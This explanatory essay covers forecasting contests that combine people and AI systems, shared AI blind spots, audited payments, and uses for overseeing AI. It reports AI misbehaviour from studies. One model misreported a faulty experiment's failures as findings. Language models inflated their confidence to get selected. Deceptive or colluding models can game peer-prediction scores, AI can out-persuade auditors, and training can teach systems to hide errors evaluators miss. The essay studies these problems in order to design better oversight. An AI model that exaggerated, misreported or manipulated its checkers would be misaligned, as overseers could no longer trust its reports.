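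Under this rule, people overrule the machine only when two of them disagree with it. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. When both give the same answer, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The rule therefore beats the machine only if the machine is right less than about 84% of the time. In practice the limit is lower because people tend to make the same mistakes. People's answers in the competition's data agreed with each other's far more than with the machine's, so a second person often repeated the first one's error. The rule also ignores how sure each person is, so a manager with decisive news about a supplier has the same vote as someone who is guessing.

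The evidence on people working with language models comes from much smaller studies than IARPA's. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment in which 78 students and other adults, in teams of three, forecast 30 questions. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 each had one of four language models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. People's own abilities predicted accuracy better than the model's benchmark scores did, which fits SAGE's finding about skilled forecasters. But 14 teams split among four models is only three or four per model, too few to show that the choice of model doesn't matter.

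The study also sorted people by how they used the model. Some adopted its answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others went back and forth with it. People chose their own approach, and abler people may have chosen differently, so the study can't establish that going back and forth is best, though it sounds best. A contest organiser could settle this by assigning the approaches at random.

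Pooling a person's finished judgements with a strong model's can make the result worse. In the venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, adding the best human judge's ranking to the best model's lowered the correlation with the outcomes from 0.74 to 0.67. SAGE's models were weak enough that almost any sensible crowd could improve their forecasts, but current models may be too strong for that.

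Governments have meanwhile made human forecasting routine. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, cites Cosmic Bazaar in the UK and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government. In a student contest on 21 policy questions that it ran with Metaculus, RAND gave separate prizes for accurate forecasts and for comments that identified key factors behind future events. A prize for comments gives people a reason to write down what they know. SAGE's participants got only a little extra weight for their forecasts for doing so. Such a prize would draw out more private information if the judges also checked whether each comment contained something that an AI forecaster had missed.

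## Where AI systems share blind spots and people do not

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition put hundreds of questions to anyone it could recruit. AI systems are now so accurate that most of those answers would add nothing, so an organiser needs to know where people can still help. The best places to look are blind spots, questions on which AI systems err in the same direction, so consulting more systems does not help. A contest also needs people who do better than the AI systems on those questions.

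The castings order meets both conditions. Any AI system without information about the night shift will underestimate the chance of a late order, but the plant manager, who knows about the shift, won't. If only one system had failed to open an email about the shift, running a second system would be cheaper than asking the manager. If the supplier had hidden its troubles from everyone, the manager would be as wrong as the AI systems.

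| | Some people do better | People do no better |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems err together | Ask people. Likely example: choosing between research proposals | Look for new evidence. Example: how fast AI will progress |
| AI systems err separately | Try another AI system first. Example: a fixation that one AI inspector misses and another catches | Average several AI systems. Example: public questions on which different developers' models disagree |

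### How similar AI systems' errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good models removes only about 15% of a single model's error variance. Spiro says the three count as about 1.3 independent models, though the usual formula gives about 1.2.

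Some of the 0.77 correlation in errors comes from luck. Two forecasters who correctly give 50% to each of a hundred coin tosses have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions, where luck may have mattered less.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared blind spots. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 percentage points too high, Claude's 7 and Gemini's 14, and luck mostly cancels out over hundreds of questions. A company could correct a general bias like this using the models' past record, without asking anybody. A bias that varies by subject is more interesting, especially if people don't have it. The table compares the models' average error with that of Metaculus forecasters on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's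 launch in November 2022.

| Subject | Human-forecast questions | Models' average error (points) | People's average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 | +25 | +25 |
| Society | 31 | +17 | +13 |
| Health | 34 | +12 | −2 |
| Economics | 20 | +8 | 0 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +7 | +7 |

On technology questions, people were as wrong as the models, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. On health questions, people's forecasts had almost no bias toward high or low, so a contest there looks more promising. But there were few questions, and the pattern didn't last. After ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts were 8 points too low on eight technology questions and 17 points too high on six health questions.

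The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. But the crowd could read the news, while the models saw only the question and its background. Current AI forecasters read the news too, so this gap is weak evidence about how they compare with crowds in 2026.

Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a newer measurement from tasks where AI agents had to apply company policies. When models from two developers both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. This is cleaner evidence than the forecasting correlation, because bad luck can't explain misreading a policy. But Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding faults that persist.

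### AI systems that check other AI systems

Shared errors do the most damage when one AI system checks another. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words. The researchers built oracles on two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built on but caught the other one. A person might also have noticed the fixations, but a company that can run the other oracle doesn't need a contest to find them.

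AI judges also tend to favour their own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so. A judge from another developer may fix the problem if each model favours only its own answers, but it won't if all the models share a preference for AI writing over human writing.

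The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff decided what counted as better, so a model may have lost marks partly for not following an unfamiliar house style. To test whether the models share this preference, Epoch could ask each one to compare a person's work with output from another developer's model.

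In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, whereas Epoch's researchers recognised that the set-up was faulty. But this was one model's mistake, and another developer's model might have caught it. In the November study, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's benchmark index, so some of their weaknesses must differ.

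### Judging research

Choosing between research proposals is the best-documented case in which people seem to know more than models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

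Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 did barely better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

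Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question they were written for, although the instructions said not to focus on that. This bias in one direction suggests that models err together, which a score near chance doesn't prove, since each model could be guessing differently. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so a better prompt removes part of this blind spot.

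The human figure is also inflated, because it covers only pairs on which somebody felt sure. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, little better than chance. About a quarter of the disagreements came from different beliefs about what would work, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% came from somebody misreading a proposal. A contest that asked about every proposal would mostly collect noise, so contests should let people judge only the comparisons they feel sure about.

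A model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal before the discussions, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. All ten researchers came from two organisations and may favour the same fashionable ideas, in which case a model would score lower for correctly ignoring one. Testing the proposals properly means carrying them out, which is expensive. The human-written proposals that Opus 4.6 started from each allowed for four months of work and $15,000 of computing a month, so testing twenty like them could cost $1.2 million in computing alone.

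Scoring by results can reverse the ranking of people and models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't directly contradict *TASTE*, because the models in *TasteVal* were given the problem and saw the result of each experiment before planning the next. People may still be better at choosing which problem to work on, but this result makes it unwise to assume so just because experts agree with one another.

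Citations provide a check that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. In *TastyBench*, frontier models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, though the researchers suspect citation growth is a flawed measure of good research.

The gap is larger on whole projects. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original researchers scored the agents' attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed the engineering but misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to abandon bad approaches. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeated nearly every failure. This comes closest to showing a blind spot that AI systems share and people do not, since the failures recurred and people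 had done the work better. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers were judging rival answers to their own questions.

Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that when agents tried to invent a training method, their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from a method human researchers had published. But Epoch chose that method after it had worked, and most human researchers who tried to match it would probably fall short too.

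### AI progress and conditional questions

Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest case in which asking skilled people doesn't help. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. That miss proves little by itself, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, though some experts Alexander mentions still don't think there is a problem.

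A contest offering $100 per nat of relative log score would have paid $230 to anyone who had said 50%. Such people are hard to find beforehand, since a good general record evidently isn't enough. Employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased models might do better. They would have truly private information, but much of it would be confidential.

People may have a better chance of outdoing AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely the castings are to be late if the company pays in advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at such questions, the systems seemed not to fully understand the concept, which would mean they shared the error. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but wouldn't guess whether the systems now beat the average smart person. A contest on these questions should therefore start with people who have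 already shown they can answer them.

Even then, it is hard to check who is right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the company had acted differently. The institute is avoiding this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which gives them the true effect of the change. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to factories, but the experiment should at least show whether AI systems and people go wrong in different places.

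### How to search for blind spots

Suppose a company uses three AI systems to label photographs of suppliers' workshops as safe or unsafe, and can afford to send an inspector to a few hundred. The obvious economy is to inspect only the workshops on which the systems disagree. That would miss every shared error, because the systems agree when they are all wrong in the same way. The company could instead search as follows:

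1. Choose workshops at random, including ones on which the AI systems agree, and send inspectors. This is an audit, a slow and costly check that settles a small, randomly chosen share of the questions.
2. Ask people to label the same photographs before they see the AI labels or the inspectors' findings.
3. Group the cases in which all the AI systems were wrong, for example by type of machine or country.
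4. Audit a fresh sample from any group with an unusual number of errors.
5. Test whether people's disagreement with the AI systems predicts the errors in that group.
6. Try cheaper remedies, such as a different prompt or another developer's model, before starting a contest.
7. Repeat the search after each model release.

The fourth step guards against coincidence. Suppose the company inspects 300 workshops, 15 of each of 20 types, and all three systems are wrong about nine. Three of those nine have old presses, so the error rate is 20% for that type and 3% overall. Even if every type had a true error rate of 3%, at least one type would still have three or more errors about one time in six.

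Suppose a fresh audit of 100 workshops with old presses confirms the problem, finding 20 errors that the AI systems share. Workers had disagreed with the AI label in 16 of those 20 cases, and in 8 of the 80 cases where the label was right. When a worker disagrees, the chance that the AI systems are wrong rises from 20% to 67%. When the worker agrees, it falls to 5%. A contest about old presses is therefore worth considering. If workers had disagreed at the same rate whether the label was right or wrong, their answers would have been useless for these workshops, however often the AI systems were wrong.

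The company should group forecasting questions by whether the machine forecast was too high or too low, because a poor Brier score may only mean that the events were hard to predict. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models, and 11 scored worse on economics than on politics. Many of the economics questions asked which narrow range a figure such as inflation would fall into, which might be harder even for a perfect forecaster, so the worse scores may not reflect a shared weakness.

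The groups must also be narrow enough to separate opposite errors. Spiro's models overestimated the chance of the technology events in the sample, while forecasters have underestimated AI progress. A company that lowered every technology forecast to correct the models' overestimates would make the underestimates of AI progress worse.

Blind spots can also disappear quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. On Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A company can cheaply run each new model on the questions it has already audited, if it has kept the answers out of the model's training data. Rerunning them shows whether old blind spots remain, but finding new ones takes another random audit.

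## Using these contests to oversee AI systems

Once a company finds a blind spot, such as workshops with old presses, it can pay people to correct its AI systems there. People now judge whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable, rather than whether an order will be late. The machine forecast becomes the system's own probability that the output is correct or acceptable, and people earn money by moving that probability in the right direction. Their answers are an oversight signal, meaning information about the output's quality that the company can use to train, correct or stop the system.

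Suppose an AI system labels 1,000 workshops safe or unsafe and gives each label a probability of being right. The simplest use of workers' corrections to these probabilities is to evaluate the system. If the system's probabilities average 97% and the corrected ones average 92%, the company should expect about 80 wrong labels instead of 30.

The corrected probability can also trigger a review. If an inspection costs $500 and a missed hazard costs $10,000 on average, a workshop is worth inspecting when its "safe" label has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A worker who lowers the probability that the label is correct from 97% to 90% therefore triggers an inspection.

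A developer could also use the corrected probability as a training reward, so that the system learns to produce labels that people think are probably right. This is the riskiest use, because the system can earn the reward even with wrong labels if they look right to people.

### Settling payments by audit

The company can't afford to inspect every workshop, so it audits a random 5% of the labels. It pays workers nothing for the rest and multiplies payments on audited labels by 20. If the machine forecast is 60% and a worker has good reason to believe 80%, the worker's expected payment at $100 per nat of relative score is

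0.05 × 20 × (0.8 × $28.77 − 0.2 × $69.31) = $9.15,

exactly as if the company had checked every label. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same method of dividing payments by the audit probability, which leaves the best report unchanged. The company has to set that probability before it sees the reports and then choose labels at random. If it audited only the labels that workers doubted, they could vouch for any other label without risk.

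The difficulty is the size of the payments. A worker now earns $575 for an audited label that is right and loses $1,386 for one that is wrong, and the standard deviation of the payment per label rises from $39 to $180. A worker who honestly makes 200 such reports earns $1,830 on average, but has more than a one-in-five chance of losing money.

Few employees would accept that, so the company might cap the loss on any audited label at $500. The table shows the effect of this cap if workers can report anything from 5% to 95%.

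| Worker's belief | Report | Expected payment without a cap | Expected payment with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $9.15 | $18.01 |
| 80% | 95% | −$4.83 | $31.76 |
| 60% | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | 5% | −$114.49 | $19.60 |

Capping losses rewards exaggeration, just as forgiving them does. Any report above about 69% risks the maximum loss of $500, so the worker who believes the probability is 80% now does best to report 95%. A worker who knows nothing beyond the machine forecast does best to report 5%.

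A company can limit losses and keep reports honest only by shrinking the gains too. The Brier score helps because its penalties are bounded, and Witkowski and colleagues note that any bounded proper rule can be rescaled to fit a fixed range. From a machine forecast of 60%, the worst possible relative Brier score is a loss of 0.84. If the company scales that loss to $500, the worker who reports 80% wins $71 or loses $167 on an audited label. Honesty is again the best strategy, but the expected payment is only $1.19, which may be too little to justify the time spent studying a photograph.

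It may be better to audit more labels where people are most likely to know something. At a 20% audit rate, the worker wins $144 or loses $347, with the same expected payoff of $9.15. The company can also give workers a starting credit, as it might for managers. *Predicting replicability* (2021) describes markets on whether scientific findings would replicate. Researchers gave participants tokens to trade with and later converted the participants' winnings into cash.

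Workers may also misreport to influence what the company does, like the plant manager who wanted a backup order. If inspections bring overtime pay, a worker who thinks a label is 96% likely to be right may report 94% to trigger an inspection. Zhou and colleagues prove that this problem arises under any proper score of fixed size, because crossing a threshold brings a fixed benefit while the penalty for a small lie is tiny.

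They also measured the problem in language models. When a model's stated confidence determined whether the coordinator selected its work, models raised their confidence by an average of 22 percentage points. Adding a Brier payment cut the increase to 7 points, but 52% of the models that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so. In a separate test, the models could see the expected payoff of each report. Subtracting the benefit of selection from their payment, as Boutilier proposed for human experts, reduced this exaggeration from 75% to 2% of cases. For an employer, excluding people who benefit from inspections from the contest is easier than adjusting their payments.

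The company has a reason not to pay workers for agreeing with each other on the 95% of labels that it doesn't audit. Such payments give workers an incentive to settle on an easy answer, which the audits then have to outweigh. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that, under natural conditions, combining audits with any of the general peer-prediction methods it considers takes at least as much auditing as using audits alone.

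Peer prediction can still make sense if audits are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates each peer-prediction method by the share of tasks a company would have to audit to do equally well. A score of 0 means the method does no better than paying people at random, and a score of 1 means it does as well as auditing every task. A method that scored 0.2 might save money if auditing one task cost more than several workers' answers.

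### Forecasting a careful reviewer's verdict

Some AI outputs have no outcome that an inspector could check. If an AI system summarizes a supplier's history, for example, the best available check may be an hour's review by a careful person. The company can ask people to forecast what that reviewer would conclude, then have the reviewer judge a few summaries chosen at random.

A small 2019 experiment tested this on claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims and spent three minutes on each making a first estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would think of each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They didn't know which claims she would study, so they had a reason to take all ten seriously.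 She then researched eight, chosen at random, over six hours.

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through their own network and later ran a modified version with online crowdworkers. The network group's average forecast scored about as well as giving 70% to an event that happens. The crowdworkers' forecasts and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to an event that happens.

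The network forecasts cost about 20% more than Van Nostrand's own research would have, counting the value of everyone's time. The organisers estimated that the forecasts' ratio of benefit to cost was 72 to 73% of that of her research, which implies that they provided roughly 87% as much information as she did. The crowdworkers' forecasts had negative value, because their central estimates were further from her conclusions than her first guesses were. But the comparison was unfair to the crowdworkers, who had less time and weren't told whose verdict they were predicting.

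This is encouraging but weak evidence that people can predict a careful reviewer, because it comes from only eight claims and one reviewer. The reviewer also judged 80% of the claims, so the experiment didn't test whether people keep trying when she will judge only 5%. The organisers doubled the payments afterwards because the scoring was too harsh, and the losses would have been even harsher if the reviewer had judged fewer claims.

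A worker who earns money by predicting the reviewer's verdict must also predict her mistakes. Suppose the worker is 90% sure that a summary leaves out something important, but the reviewer would have only a 30% chance of finding the omission. If she never objects to a sound summary, the worker's best forecast is a 27% chance that she will object. The company sees 27% and concludes that the summary is probably fine.

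Letting the worker tell the reviewer where to look solves much of this problem. If a tip raises the reviewer's chance of finding the omission to 95%, the best forecast rises to 86%. Similarly, in the 2019 experiment, Van Nostrand saw the forecasters' sources and models before she reached her verdict, but not their probabilities or general opinions. The organisers worried that this would make the forecasts self-fulfilling, since the forecasters influenced what she read. That is a real drawback, but without some way to point the reviewer to evidence, people would have little reason to use information that she would never find on her own.

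Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests also asking people what they themselves believe. Someone who predicts the reviewer well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. The company could send those cases to a second reviewer.

A language model can also do the forecasting. *AI safety via market making* proposes training one model to predict what a person will eventually think about a question, while another looks for arguments that would change the person's mind. If no further argument moves the prediction, it should match what the person would believe after hearing every side.

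Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version without people. One copy of a model gave a probability and another copy argued against it for up to ten rounds. The change in accuracy, averaged over each family of models, ranged from a 1% loss to a 10% gain across question sets. They did not test deliberately deceptive traders, and two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

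### Peer prediction among language models

Both designs need somebody to judge at least a few outputs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried to do without, by adapting peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The method then works as follows:

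1. Ask the expert how likely it is that model B would give the answer it gave.
2. Show the expert model A's answer, and ask again.
3. Pay A the increase in the logarithm of the probability.
4. Repeat for every pair of models, and average the payments.

If A's answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 30%, A earns ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If a misleading answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, A loses 0.69 nats. Honest, informative answers should make other answers easier to predict. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the models it scores.

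Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions in subjects from mathematics to law. In the training experiment, they first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had an expert with only 135 million parameters rank pairs of answers, and trained the Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. Having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly worked less well.

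Direct grading did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the problem relies heavily on a witness, so false testimony harms the juror's predictions more and earns the witness a lower score.

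The method is much less reliable on individual questions. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. A company could use the scores to compare systems over thousands of answers, but it shouldn't rely on them to approve a single workshop.

The scores also tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Given the negative correlation for general knowledge, the method may be unreliable where answers depend on facts rather than reasoning.

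The method can also fail when several models are deceptive. With four models and an expert of 7 billion parameters, it penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million parameters, it still mostly favoured honesty, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues have no proof that the method resists collusion.

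### Shared errors and an independent answer

A blind spot that all the models share is harder to deal with than one deceptive model. Honesty in Qiu and colleagues' theorem means reporting one's own answer, so the models can all make the same mistake and still count as honest.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 workshops are unsafe. Most of the AI systems catch 180 of them but label the other 20, which have old presses, safe. They make no other mistakes. One system labels every workshop correctly. Workers call 80% of the unsafe workshops and 10% of the safe ones unsafe, and their errors are unrelated to the AI systems'. If the expert knows all these rates and sees only the labels, the average payments in nats are:

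| What the system's label has to help predict | System that shares the error | System that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| The label of another system that shares the error | 0.471 | 0.406 |
| A worker's label | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| A worker's label, once the expert has seen the shared AI label | 0 | 0.026 |

When AI systems predict only each other, the correct one scores lower. Training on these payments would teach it to make the common mistake.

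Adding one worker to a pool of AI systems doesn't solve this. Predicting another AI system is much easier than predicting a person, so workers' answers need more than about 71% of the weight before the correct system wins. The last row of the table suggests a better approach, which is to pay only for information that the shared AI label doesn't already explain. This applies the same idea as scoring crowdworkers separately within each group of items that a model gave the same answer, and it pays nothing for repeating the common mistake.

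Qiu and colleagues reply, in part, that somebody who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-informed answer can help the expert predict mistaken ones. Their models also wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words, whereas the table uses only labels. If the correct system explained that the press had a hidden fault which others would overlook, the expert might predict the other labels perfectly. Even then, the correct system would only tie at 0.471. It would still need workers' answers to come out ahead, though with much less weight on them.

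The argument therefore holds when AI systems judge only each other, and people can break the tie if their errors differ from the AI systems' errors. If no AI system gets the old presses right, ranking their answers cannot produce the correct one, so a person has to supply it.

### What researchers have tested

Scientific replication is the closest real example of paying for many judgements and checking only a few. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced SCORE, a programme to rate confidence in 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports that researchers expected to check only about 250 of them, or 8%, by new experiments or new data. One team therefore used markets designed for cases in which only some claims are tested, together with a form of peer prediction. In *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability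 of published work* (2023), people traded alongside bots trained on the results of past replications.

These projects judged research by people, not the output of AI systems. The table sets out how far the evidence reaches.

| Design | What researchers have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments settled by audit | Markets on scientific claims; language models reporting confidence in their own work | Paying people to correct an AI system's confidence in its output |
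| Forecasting a reviewer | 19 forecasters and a group of crowdworkers, with eight verdicts | Forecasting verdicts on AI output, with few of them ever given |
| Peer prediction among models | Questions with known answers, which the method didn't use | Adding people's answers to correct shared errors |

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people for evidence as well as probabilities. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions, and once enough have arrived, the market settles by a random draw weighted towards the model with more correct answers. This could reveal the cases that an AI system gets wrong. However, a language model checks the evidence, and its ruling stands unless a trader puts up money to dispute it. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the system being tested might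 therefore reject the most useful questions. The proposal is so far only theoretical.

### When the auditor makes the same mistake

An audit corrects a blind spot only if the auditor doesn't share it. An inspector who reads the AI system's report first, or who never tests the guard on an old press, may confirm a wrong label. Under the 5% audit, a worker who correctly lowered that label's probability can then lose hundreds of dollars. Workers who notice this will start predicting the inspector's mistakes, and the contest will seem to confirm that the AI system is accurate.

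The company can reduce this risk by using audits that rely on different evidence. An inspector at the workshop can see things that another look at the photograph would miss, and injury records may reveal hazards that every inspector missed. The company can also send a second inspector to some workshops without revealing the first one's verdict, and include a few workshops where it already knows of a fault. If inspectors often miss the known faults, the company should fix the audits before using them to decide payments. Audits can't reveal a hazard that leaves no trace in any of the evidence, and a contest can reveal it only if somebody knows about it.

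### When an AI system persuades the people checking it

People may also lose their independence by talking to the AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI systems and elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

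The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

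Hackenburg and colleagues name auditors among the people whom a misaligned AI system might try to persuade. Their experiments didn't test this, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on auditors. Nobody paid the participants for reaching the right answer, and few had private evidence such as having worked on the press in question. Much of the persuasion also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But later fading does little to help a company whose worker has to approve a label the same afternoon.

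The company should therefore save each worker's answer before showing the AI system's explanation, just as it would before showing a machine forecast. If workers need the explanation, the company can keep it short and ask for a few claims that they can check. It can also show the explanation to a random half of the workers and compare both groups' answers with the audits. If the workers who saw it approve more wrong labels, the explanations are doing harm, even if workers say they help.

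### When training removes only the errors people can see

Using the corrected probabilities to train the AI system adds a risk that the system will learn which labels the workers and inspectors will accept, rather than how to label workshops correctly. If the workers and inspectors catch every error in the training examples, both approaches earn the same reward, and the difference appears only later, when the system labels a workshop whose fault they can't see.

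*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof covers training that rewards a system for its behaviour and does not favour any one of the systems that perform equally well on the training examples. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the result may be a system that gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of those the system believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will learn to give the evaluator's answers.

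The first result shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it will. The theorems also assume a system that always makes the best possible choice. Real training may favour one kind of system over another, and examining the model's internals may help to distinguish them. Still, the theorem about predictable mistakes is a serious warning for a company whose inspectors regularly miss the same fault.

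The company can watch for the problem by keeping some audits out of training. Suppose these audits find the following:

| Share of all labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and workers notice | 6% | 1% |
| Wrong, and workers don't notice | 4% | 4% |
| Total wrong | 10% | 5% |

The errors that workers notice have fallen by five-sixths. The separate audits show that total errors have fallen by only half, and that workers miss four out of five of those that remain. Training has made the system more accurate, but the contest is now much worse at finding the system's mistakes. If the second row had risen, training would have been teaching the system to hide errors, or at least to make ones that people can't see.

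These audits are useful only as long as the developer doesn't train on them or keep changing the training until the results look good. They should cover hazards that the training examples left out, and ideally come from inspectors who took no part in the training. A cautious company would spend some time using the contest to evaluate the system and trigger reviews before using it as a reward.

### When there are too few experts

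Forecasting a reviewer's verdict saves the reviewer's time, because she can judge five summaries instead of a hundred. This helps when reviewers are scarce, as in a company where only two people understand old presses and both already have full-time jobs. But it may not save money. At the costs in the 2019 experiment, forecasting a hundred claims would cost 20% more than having Van Nostrand research all of them, before paying for any verdicts.

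Using fewer forecasters could change that. In the network group, most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. One of the best participants often answered first, so two randomly chosen people might not do as well. A company that knows who its best forecasters are could ask them first and stop when more answers no longer help.

Using scarce experts only where the AI system has a known blind spot also makes sense. In the earlier example of 100 audited workshops with old presses, even after the company corrects the AI system's overconfidence about old presses, using the workers' answers would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. By the earlier formula, about 18 audits would be enough to detect that gain, though a few dozen would be safer.

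If the company audits only 5% of labels, it will need 800 workshops to get 40 audits. For a first trial, it would do better to choose 40 workshops with old presses and inspect all of them. Then it doesn't have to multiply the payments, and the worker who moves a forecast from 60% to 80% risks $69 instead of $1,386.
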